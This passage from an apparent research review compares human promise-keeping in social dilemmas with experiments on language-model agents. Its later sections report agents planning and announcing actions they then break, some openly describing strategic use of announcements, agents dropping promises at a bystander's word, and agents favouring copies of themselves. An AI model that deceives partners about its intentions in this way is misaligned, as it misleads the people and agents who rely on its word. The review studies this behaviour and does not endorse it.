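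The gap between 79% and 33% in the original experiment greatly overstates how much making a promise changes a person's behavior, because people chose whether to promise. They didn't choose whether their session allowed messages, so comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem. In that comparison, the chance to write a message raised the rate of rolling by 22 to 24 percentage points.

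### Promises in someone else's words

If people dislike breaking their word by a fixed amount, the wording of the promise shouldn't matter. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) tested this by giving each B two sheets of paper, one blank and one that read "I promise to choose Roll." B put one in an envelope for A. The table compares these sessions with their earlier ones, in which staying out also paid $5.

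| | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Printed promise or blank sheet | 52% | 58% | 29% |
| B's own words | 74% | 67% | 50% |

The printed promise had much less effect than free writing, especially on A players. They went in about as often as they did without any messages, so the printed promise does not seem to have reassured them. B players rolled somewhat more often than they did without messages, but each condition had fewer than 50 B players, so the difference could be due to chance.

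The failure of a printed promise counts against the simplest version of a fixed cost of lying, in which all false statements are equally bad. It isn't strong evidence for guilt aversion either. Guilt aversion can explain the failure by supposing that the printed promise didn't raise expectations, but it could equally have explained a success. The published version, *Bare promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2010), reports only limited support for either explanation.

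The instructions may have weakened these promises by stating that they weren't binding, as in Bochet and Putterman's experiment. People who write their own promises may also convince others by the effort they put in. One B in Santa Barbara drew up a table of the payoffs and promised not to choose the selfish option, and another wrote "You have my word". Both As chose In, but both Bs then took the selfish option, Don't Roll.

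### Promises in groups

Most social dilemmas involve more than two people, and the formulas give different predictions in those cases. In the four-player public-goods game with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, a player who promised to contribute 10 tokens gains 6 by keeping the tokens instead, and each of the other three players loses 4. A player with a preference for promise-keeping therefore contributes if c is at least 6.

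Whether a guilt-averse player does better by contributing depends on whether guilt grows with the number of people let down. Take a player with guilt sensitivity g who believes the others put the chance of a full contribution at t. If the player feels guilty about the total loss of 12, contributing is better when gt is at least 0.5. If only the loss to a typical member counts, gt has to be at least 1.5. Two-player experiments can't show which assumption is right.

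The two explanations should predict different behavior when a contribution barely helps the others. If breaking a promise costs each of them 0.40 instead of 4, guilt about their losses is a tenth as large, while c stays the same. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, varied how much a member's cooperation could help the group and found that discussion raised cooperation even when one person's contribution hardly mattered. They took this as evidence for commitment and against group identity, because someone who cooperates out of concern for the group should cooperate less when it helps the group less.

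The result also fits a preference for keeping promises better than it fits guilt aversion as Charness and Dufwenberg define it. A defender of guilt aversion could reply that people feel guilty about not doing what others expected, however little money the others lose. That version of guilt aversion is harder to tell apart from a dislike of breaking promises.

*Explaining discussion-induced cooperation* (Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes, 1988) found that promises predicted cooperation only in groups where everyone had promised. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who hadn't. If breaking a promise were equally bad for everyone in every situation, promises should have predicted cooperation in these groups too.

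People may treat a promise in a group as part of a bargain that lapses if anyone doesn't join. This would fit Di Bartolomeo and colleagues' distinction between agreements and one-sided promises, and would help explain how one person can undermine cooperation by staying silent. But Orbell and colleagues didn't assign promises at random, and the groups in which everyone promised may have been more cooperative from the start.

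The one-way messages that Koukoumelis and colleagues studied hardly ever contained promises, yet they raised contributions sharply. The effect of communication in groups therefore can't depend entirely on people keeping their word.

### Promises when the stakes are high

In all these laboratory games, keeping a promise cost a few dollars. Television game shows provide some evidence about larger sums. In the final round of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that person gets everything. If both steal, neither gets anything.

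This game differs slightly from a prisoner's dilemma because a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way. Stealing pays more only if the opponent splits, so contestants have less reason to steal out of fear than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, which probably makes cooperation easier.

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied contestants playing for an average of more than $20,000. About half of them chose to split, and those who had explicitly promised to split were more likely to do so. Many people evidently pass up a chance to win thousands of dollars by lying.

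Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, studied a similar Dutch show and distinguished promises that contestants volunteered from promises the host asked for. Contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised at the host's request were not. A contestant can hardly refuse when the host asks, so even those who plan to take the money will promise. The declarations that Dawes and colleagues required had the same weakness.

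We can't tell from the shows why contestants kept their promises. Millions of people, including friends and employers, may see a contestant lie, so reputation is a much stronger motive than in an anonymous laboratory experiment. Promises also weren't assigned at random, so contestants who were already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to make them.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

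For promises made in a conversation, the evidence better supports a preference for keeping promises than a concern for what others expect. Most talk in social dilemmas is of this kind, since everyone can speak and is tempted to defect. Vanberg's experiment, the most direct test, supports the preference for keeping promises. The first Rome experiment partly agrees, and Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's result is consistent with it. Expectations also matter, but in the experiment that changed them most cleanly, a large change in expectations produced only a small change in behaviour.

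The formula is too simple, however, because it treats the dislike of breaking a promise as fixed. That dislike seems to depend on who received the promise, on whether the others promised too, and perhaps on whether the speaker chose the words. Why people keep one-sided promises is still an open question, because the best experiment on them favours guilt aversion instead.

The two explanations also require different things of a language-model agent. A guilt-averse agent would have to estimate what its partner expects and give that estimate weight when it chooses. An agent with a preference for keeping promises would only have to be more likely to contribute 10 tokens because it had written "I will contribute 10". Training for honesty or a tendency to act consistently with earlier text in the prompt could produce this behavior.

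Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating Vanberg's partner switch with agents, which is easier than with people because researchers can also edit the conversation. They could give an agent a new partner who was promised cooperation by a different agent, or delete the agent's own promise from its prompt while leaving it in its partner's. An agent that still cooperates after its promise is deleted can't be cooperating because of that promise.

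## Whether language models keep their announcements

Nobody knows whether a language model can feel anything like guilt, but an agent could keep its promises without feeling guilt, because it was trained to be honest, imitates people, or needs to protect its record.

An agent trained to be truthful should keep even promises that someone else wrote for it, while one that imitates people should keep the promises it volunteers more reliably than those written for it. An agent that keeps promises only to protect its reputation should break them in a one-shot game but keep them when it will meet the same partners again.

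### Announcements that the models did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for three to five players. The prompt explained the rules, told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked for its actual choice. The researchers wrote all the announcements. They tested each model five times on every distinct combination of announcements and took its most common answer as its choice.

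Two of the games are clear social dilemmas. One is a public-goods game in which each player has 5 tokens and contributions to the pool are multiplied by 1.5. The other is the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. In a group of five, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value but pays only $1.20 more, because the other four pay the rest of the extra cost. Yet each diner nets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

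The other games involve different problems. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one volunteer is enough to save everyone from a loss. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a lake collapses if the players catch too many fish. In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes.

On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers sorted these breaks by their effects, assuming that everyone else kept their word. They then calculated how often models made each kind of break when it was possible:

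| Effect of breaking the announcement | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the agent | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The overall rate therefore includes many broken announcements that no one would mind. Suppose an agent has announced a catch of 2 fish and two others have announced 4 each. The lake collapses if the total is above 9, so if all three keep their word, nobody gets anything. If the first agent catches 1 fish instead of 2, it breaks its announcement but saves the lake.

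An agent that ignored its announcements and always chose the same action would break half of them in the three games with two actions and five-sixths in the three games with six, or two-thirds overall. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% at every group size. The average of 56.6% is lower, so announcements may have had some influence on the other models, but not much.

The models differed most in the public-goods game. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke about 83% of their announcements, always by contributing less than announced. A model that never contributes would also break about 83%, because it would keep only its announcements of 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42% and 49%. Qwen3-30B broke none, but its five answers often disagreed, so some individual answers probably did break announcements.

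### Did the models notice?

GPT-5.1 classified the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half didn't mention the announcement. This share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Another 4% mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change, and 30% described the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16%, the model wrote openly about breaking its word or using announcements strategically.

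*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* concludes that most of these breaks look more like unreflective payoff maximisation than deliberate deception. The evidence is limited, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", which can leave out considerations that affected the model's choice. Some breaks may also be plain mistakes. In one case, Qwen3-30B's reasoning supported catching 0 fish, as it had announced, but its final answer was 5.

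### Why these were weak promises

The models had not chosen their announcements, and people keep promises less reliably when someone else has asked for them or supplied the words. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout. Each announcement was just a number or one of two options, with no reasons and no request to the others, so it was more like the numerical messages that failed to raise contributions among students at Brown than like a promise made in conversation.

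The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too, but the evidence from human experiments gives some reason to doubt this. A fairer test lets the agents choose their own announcements.

### Announcements that the agents wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, ran such a test with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, sent a public message stating an action, read the others' messages, and then chose its actual action. The agents then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again before the next round. They were still told to maximise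 their payout.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
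| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, but it had nothing to gain there by doing so. Each player earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own effort. If the other four choose 5, a player earns 5 by also choosing 5 and only 4 by choosing 4. An announcement of 5 is therefore self-committing, as in the stag hunt. But every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, where keeping a promise to order the cheap dish would have cost $3.80.

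In the two social dilemmas, more than 90% of broken announcements by each of the three models were planned, meaning that the private plan already contained the mismatch between action and announcement. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, the figure for GPT-5.2 was only 4.5%. The planning prompt may have encouraged mismatches, since it asked what the agent would do and then, separately, what it would say. Still, these agents could clearly represent the difference between the two, which makes it less likely that models usually break announcements because they fail to detect the mismatch.

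### Honest announcements without cooperation

In the public-goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and very few by the end. They may have learned to keep promises to contribute, or they may have stopped making them. We can tell which by calculating average contributions from the payoffs that Shi and colleagues report, since a group's average payoff in this game is 5 + 0.5 × its average contribution.

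| | Announcements broken, round 1 | Round 10 | Average contribution (of 5), round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 became honest by changing its announcements to match its contributions, which were almost nothing. Honesty raises cooperation only when it changes what someone does, as when a person keeps a costly promise.

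Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like people do after a good conversation. Its announcements became reliable after the first round and its contributions then rose steadily, although people's contributions usually fall over the rounds. The agents could see one another's records, so this behavior is consistent with keeping its word to protect its reputation. It is less consistent with a general habit of truthfulness, because that habit should have prevented the false announcements in round one.

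The announcements may not have caused the rise. Every group in the experiment could make them, so there is no comparison group without them, and Claude agents might have built up cooperation just by watching one another's contributions.

### Cooperation without honest announcements

GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke nearly all of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, so each earned $2.00 a round. Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and each earned $2.99 a round, just under the $3.00 available from cooperation.

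A breaking rate measures only whether actions match words, so a diner who orders a cheaper dish than announced counts the same as one who orders a more expensive dish at the others' expense. A similar case occurred in the earlier one-shot experiment, where Llama-3.3-70B ordered the cheap dish every time its assigned announcement was "expensive".

It is unclear why Llama 4 Maverick announced the opposite of what it did. Its agents didn't seem to benefit from the announcements. Nearly all of them cooperated in every round, yet they gave one another an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5. Anyone who used these ratings to choose partners would have avoided the most cooperative diners in the experiment.

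### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also tested groups in which one or two agents used a different model from the rest. The largest differences in earnings appeared in the Diner's Dilemma. A Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 a round, while the others earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. These gaps were present in all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's message.

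The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. When the other agents promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too and ends up paying for their expensive meals.

The payoffs support part of this account. If the other four always order the expensive dish, a lone diner gets $2.00 by joining them and loses $1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's average of $0.82 then implies that it ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time. At that rate the others should have earned $2.37, which they did. The same calculation for the Claude group gives 52%. Llama earned less than the others because it sometimes cooperated with agents that hardly ever did.

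It is less clear that Llama cooperated because it believed the announcements. When Llama agents played among themselves, they all announced the expensive dish but still ordered the cheap one, so they didn't treat their own announcements as binding either. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the result was reversed, and the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. A fixed difference in how the models understand announcements can't explain this reversal.

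Results from groups that use a single model poorly predicted results in these mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama did better than the other two models when each played with copies of itself, but far worse when it was the only Llama in a group with them. The gaps were smaller in the public-goods game, at no more than 0.45 per round, so how much the mix matters also depends on the game.

### Promises in the agents' own words

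More recent experiments give agents more freedom in what they say. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents played a contribution game with up to 20 tokens each. Qwen contributed nothing when agents could not communicate. In the games with communication, it made 143 explicit promises, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke 13.3% of them. Qwen was by far the worst promise-breaker in the study, but it still kept most of its promises. Grok cooperated only 16% of the time without communication, but it seldom deceived anyone.

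These rates are much lower than 56.6%, as one would expect if models, like people, take their own promises more seriously than assigned ones. But in some conditions the experiment also added managers, wages and enforcement. Agents that might lose something by breaking a promise have a reason to keep it that is unrelated to having given their word.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested public messages between models that could attack one another, and found that communication reduced war overall. Some agents announced that they would hold back, and after a peaceful period they could point to their record as a reason to continue. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the record. Nearly half of GPT-5's messages contained open talk of dominance or of striking first, compared with 0.2% of Claude Sonnet's.

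*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tries to distinguish several ways a message could make repeated play more stable. Its strategic content might matter, as might the mere presence of extra text, the sender's name, or how the message combines with the partner's past actions. Only the strategic content would resemble a promise, and even that could work without one, for instance by suggesting a plan.

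Among people, only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether agents follow this rule in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models took up a released promise again if a bystander told them to.

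This suggests that the models treated a promise much like an instruction that any participant could cancel or renew. This is a serious difference from people, whose willingness to keep a promise in Vanberg's experiment depended strongly on whether they had made it to that particular partner. An agent that lets anyone release it from a promise could break its promise to contribute because a free rider told it to.

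Agents can also make promises that they have no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes these from feasible promises that an agent later breaks. For example, an agent without memory between sessions can promise to cooperate next week but will not remember the promise then. A person who forgets a promise may remember it when reminded, but this agent would need an outside record. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* found that agents can keep such a record themselves, in a ledger of their current commitments, if they also have the rule about who may release them from a commitment.

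### What can replace a promise

If agents don't reliably keep their word, a system's designers can change the game so that cooperating is in each agent's interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of doing this with six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents, prompted to maximise their own points, played a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price.

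Their prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The four mechanisms change this game as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same two agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Suppose both cooperate until one defects and then defect forever. Cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 in total, while defecting at once is worth 3 + 4 = 7.
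- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but can see what their new partner did in recent rounds.
- **Mediation.** Agents may hand their decision to a mediator with a public rule, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect for the one who did". An agent that delegates can't be exploited, so it has no reason to refuse.
- **Contracts.** Agents can agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

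For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a rule, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues measured success on a scale where universal defection scores 0% and universal cooperation scores 100%. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch to better-earning models |
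|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column matters because users who want high earnings will tend to replace an agent that keeps unenforced promises when it could earn more by breaking them. By contrast, with repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate well with one another also earn the most.

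The poor result for reputation suggests that a public record may not make agents keep their word. In theory, the fuller record can support complete cooperation in these games, yet it did worse than the simpler one. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. But these records listed only actions. A record of which promises an agent had kept might work better, but the study didn't test one.

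Contracts only work if someone can enforce the payments, and everyone has to trust the mediator. Weaker models also struggled to use contracts and mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when delegating was in their interest.

Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of the comparison in *CoopEval* because, they argued, defection remains the dominant choice after any conversation. By the same argument, talk shouldn't help people cooperate, but in experiments it does. *CoopEval* shows that enforceable agreements work well among these agents, but not how much of the gain they could have achieved by talking alone.

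### Does the human effect carry over?

Language models probably don't keep their announcements when they are told to maximise their payout. In the first round of the public-goods game, before reputation could help them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke at least 97% of the announcements they had written themselves. People in one-shot games with strangers keep most of the promises they make in conversation, even though they would earn more by breaking them. This gap remains if an agent's later announcements are honest because it announces that it will defect.

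The comparison is still not quite fair to the models. Experimenters usually tell people the payoffs and let them decide how much they care about the money, whereas these prompts specified how much the models should care. Models broke free-form promises less often, so agents with a neutral prompt might keep their word even when breaking it would bring a higher payoff. No experiment described here tests that in a one-shot social dilemma with a comparison group that cannot communicate.

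For now, an agent's announcement is best treated as a forecast of what it will do, and the reliability of that forecast has to be measured for the particular model, game and partners. When a broken promise would do serious damage, a contract or a mediator is a safer basis for cooperation than an announcement alone.

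## Group identity among people and among copies of a model

Talking might raise cooperation even when nobody makes a promise, because it can make people feel that they belong together. Group identity is this sense of belonging to a "we", which makes the group's payoff count as one's own concern. A simple formula for the utility of a player with a group identity is

own payoff + w × (total payoff of the other group members).

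The number w is the weight a player gives to the other group members' payoffs relative to their own. Outsiders' payoffs get no weight. In the four-player public-goods game with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, a player who contributes all ten tokens loses 6 and gives the other three a total of 12. The player therefore prefers to contribute if w is above 1/2, whether or not they have promised anything.

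Conversation also has other effects that are easy to mistake for group identity. People who have met are less anonymous, so they may cooperate to avoid looking bad. They may also come to like the particular people they met, whereas group identity extends to members they have never met. And they may reciprocate, giving because others give, whereas w doesn't depend on what the others do.

### The argument that discussion creates a "we"

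Robyn Dawes, who had tested what groups need to talk about, developed the identity explanation with the political scientists Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) sets out the argument and the ten years of experiments behind it.

Caporael and colleagues start from the psychologist Henri Tajfel's work on minimal groups. Tajfel divided people at random but told them that the division reflected something trivial, such as whether they had overestimated the number of dots in a picture. Participants never met the other members of their group, yet they gave them more money than they gave people in the other group. Caporael and colleagues reason that discussing a shared dilemma should create a much stronger bond than counting dots. That bond could explain why the groups that Dawes had barred from asking for commitments cooperated as much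 as those in which everyone declared a choice.

One of their experiments removed any selfish reason to give. Nine strangers each had $5, and a lottery picked five who could give theirs up to provide $10 bonuses for the group members. A giver's own bonus depended only on whether the other four gave, so giving always cost $5 and earned the giver nothing. Without discussion, 28% gave, compared with 24 out of 25 after a discussion. Promises can explain the increase, because the groups were free to agree that everyone the lottery picked would give.

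To separate the two explanations, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes changed who would benefit. They divided 14 strangers at random into two groups of seven, in separate rooms. Each person could keep $6 or give it up so that six other people would get $2 each. Everyone would get $12 if they all gave and $6 if they all kept their money.

Half of the groups initially heard that the money would go to their own members. The others heard that it would go to the other room, and that any money they received would come from there. Some groups then talked for up to ten minutes, while the rest stayed silent. Three minutes before the decision, the experimenters told half of the groups that the beneficiaries had switched. The table shows how many people gave.

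| Money was going to | Money finally went to | Silence | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| own group | own group | 38% | 79% |
| own group | other group | 30% | 59% |
| other group | own group | 45% | 32% |
| other group | other group | 20% | 29% |

Discussion roughly doubled giving when the money stayed in the room, but made little difference when it was always going to the other room. Caporael and colleagues see this as evidence of a bias towards one's own group. If discussion had only reminded people to do the right thing, it should have increased giving to the other room as well.

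### Identity or agreement?

The third row is harder to explain by group identity. These people talked with their own group and then learned that it would benefit after all, yet only 32% gave, fewer than in silent groups. If talking had created a group identity, they should have been generous. Defenders of the identity explanation could reply that people bond only when they discuss a shared problem, and that these groups had discussed giving money to someone else.

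But the second row suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on the group benefiting. Discussion raised giving by 41 percentage points when the money was always going to the group's own members, and by 29 points when it went to the other room after a switch. Only about 12 of the 41 points depended on who received the money. *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) interprets the giving after a switch as commitment, since people honoured their agreement even though someone else would benefit. Each percentage for discussion comes from only eight conversations, so the 12 points could easily be too high or too low.

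Identity and commitment are hard to separate because an ordinary discussion of a dilemma can produce both. Bouas and Komorita (1996), in *Group Discussion and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, therefore compared groups of four that discussed the dilemma with groups that discussed an important but unrelated issue. According to Meleady and colleagues, people identified equally strongly with their group after either kind of discussion, as measured by a questionnaire. But those who had discussed the dilemma cooperated more. Bouas and Komorita conclude that identity may not be enough, and that a perceived consensus to cooperate is the best explanation.

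The experimenters also tried to create group identity without conversation, by having group members share the outcome of a lottery. This increased neither group identity nor cooperation, so it provides little evidence about how a strong group identity would affect cooperation.

*Encouraging cooperation* (2008) also kept promises about the dilemma out of the conversation. Dividing people into minimal groups created only relatively weak solidarity. When people first worked together on an unrelated coordination task that mattered to them, they cooperated more with both members of their own group and outsiders. Stronger group identity can't explain the extra cooperation with outsiders, which the study attributes to norms of cooperation that the task had brought to mind. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also prefers social norms to group identity as an explanation of why communication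 works.

Some of what looks like group identity may come from reduced anonymity. *The sound of silence in prisoner's dilemma and dictator games* (Bohnet and Frey, 1999) found that players became more cooperative and generous when they could identify each other, even if they didn't talk. Expecting something in return can't fully explain this, because the recipient in a dictator game has no way to repay the giver. But identification isn't always enough for high cooperation. In the 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, most members of the silent groups defected even though they sat face to face.

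Fear of exposure doesn't seem to explain the effect of discussion either. Meleady and colleagues describe an experiment in which Norbert Kerr and others (1997) told groups that a camera would record their discussion. The experimenters later showed some groups a destroyed tape and assured them that nobody would learn what any individual had chosen. These groups cooperated as much as groups whose members expected their choices to become public.

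Group identity is therefore probably a secondary influence on people's choices. People favour their own group even without talking, and discussing a shared problem may strengthen this preference somewhat. Meleady and colleagues suggest that identity forms early in a discussion and makes people more willing to join a consensus, which then affects their choices more directly. This is plausible and consistent with most of the results, but hard to test because identity and consensus would usually grow together.

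### What "we" could mean for a model

Two language-model agents could belong to the same group in at least four senses. They could share a name, such as "Claude". They could share weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. They could share a principal, the person or organisation they act for. Or their prompts could assign them to the same team, as Tajfel assigned people to groups.

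An AI agent's group identities can easily conflict. Two copies of one model may negotiate for rival companies, while two different models may work for the same company. A prompt can also give an agent false information about any of these identities.

A shared principal is the only one of the four that directly gives agents a common interest. If two agents work for the same company and aim only to increase its total earnings, there is no social dilemma between them, because neither has a separate payoff to protect. The other three matter only if they lead the model to give weight to the other agent's payoff. A company whose agent is negotiating with a copy of itself would presumably not want the agent to give weight to the copy's payoff.

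### Cooperating with an exact copy

An agent may also have a reason to cooperate with a copy even if it doesn't care about the copy. Suppose Susan's partner in the prisoner's dilemma is an exact copy of her, in the same position and with the same information. She can expect the copy to choose as she does. Either both work hard and get 7 each, or both slack and get 6 each, so it seems she should work hard.

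Working hard can be Susan's better choice even if the copy doesn't always choose as she does. If the copy makes the same choice with probability q, her expected payoff is 7q + 5(1 − q) from working hard and 6q + 8(1 − q) from slacking, so working hard is better when q is above 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about this argument. Under evidential decision theory, Susan should treat her choice as evidence about the copy's, so she should work hard. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only the effects of her choice. Her choice doesn't cause the copy's, and slacking earns her 1 more whatever the copy does, so she should slack.

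This reason for cooperating differs from group identity. It would apply to a hated rival who was sure to make the same choice, but not to a teammate whose choice was unrelated. It weakens if two copies have different instructions, or if random variation in their outputs makes them choose differently. Talking could weaken it too, because once one copy has sent a message and the other has replied, they no longer have exactly the same information or position.

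GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for a "fork" of itself as highly as its own (w = 1 for the copy), which seems closer to group identity. But caring about a copy and expecting it to make the same choice both favour cooperation, so we can't tell from a high contribution alone which one caused it.

### Telling models that they face themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models play when they believe their partner is the same model. Two agents played a public-goods game for 20 rounds, receiving 10 points each round. Every point in the pool returned 0.8 points to each agent. The agents couldn't exchange messages, so the experiment tests the effect of a shared name without communication.

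The prompt described each model's partner either as another AI agent or by the model's own name. The name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3-235B. Long and Teplica also told each agent to prioritise collective welfare, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasoning or remind the agents of their partner's identity every round. The table shows how much the model's own name changed average contributions when both agents had the same kind of instruction.

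| | Collective, first wording | Collective, reworded | Neutral, first wording | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, first wording | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

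With the first wording, the name lowered contributions between agents with collective instructions and raised them between selfish agents. Long and Teplica write at one point that selfish pairs contributed less, but this contradicts their figures. With the new wording, the average size of the change, up or down, fell from 1.8 points to 0.4 across all nine combinations of instructions.

The large increases between selfish agents may come from a mistake in the prompts. In the paper's appendix, the first selfish prompt that includes the model's name leaves out the instruction to maximise one's own payoff. If Long and Teplica used this version, they were comparing agents that were told to maximise their own payoff with agents that weren't. With the reworded prompts, which include the instruction, the increases nearly vanish or turn into decreases.

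The drop between collective agents needs another explanation. The repeated reminders may have made the agents suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about the "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its partner's name. Long and Teplica also never showed an agent a different model's name, so seeing any name, not just its own, could have caused the effect.

In the third study, four copies of the same model really did play together. All four had the same instructions, and each point in the pool now paid every player 0.4 points. The prompt mentioned either three other AIs or three others with the model's name. Long and Teplica ran 50 games for each version and found different effects across the models:

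- Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round with the name when it had collective instructions, and more in the first half of the game when it had neutral ones. With selfish instructions, there was no significant difference.
- Llama 4 Maverick contributed up to 1.5 points more with collective instructions. With selfish instructions, it stopped cooperating earlier and contributed less.
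- Qwen3 contributed more in the first five rounds with collective instructions, and up to 2.5 points more with selfish ones.
- GPT-4o showed no significant differences.

Both a sense of "we" and the argument about exact copies predict that contributions will rise when models know they are playing with themselves. The third study gives some support for this, but contributions fell among selfish Llama agents and did not clearly change for GPT-4o, which counts against a general rule. Repeated rounds also make the results harder to interpret, because a small increase by one agent early on can lead the others to contribute more later.

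The models' explanations, which Long and Teplica requested only in the first study, don't settle which reason influenced their choices. The models seldom mentioned playing against themselves. Some remarked that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities, which is closer to the argument about copies than to a feeling of belonging. But models' explanations of their choices are often unreliable.

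### Group labels in newer experiments

Experiments from 2026 give better evidence that group labels affect agents. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that a group label alone was enough to produce favouritism. The amount depended on whether giving left the agent with less, and agents also copied how they had seen their group behave. The copying suggests that some apparent loyalty is conformity, so an agent that has seen its group share with outsiders might do the same.

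This resembles Tajfel's result among people, as one would expect if models imitate human behaviour. But labels can make cooperation worse. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found this in mixed populations where agents could see which model family the others belonged to, as they often can in real systems. A label that makes agents favour their own family can leave a mixed group worse off, because most of the partners they need may belong to other families.

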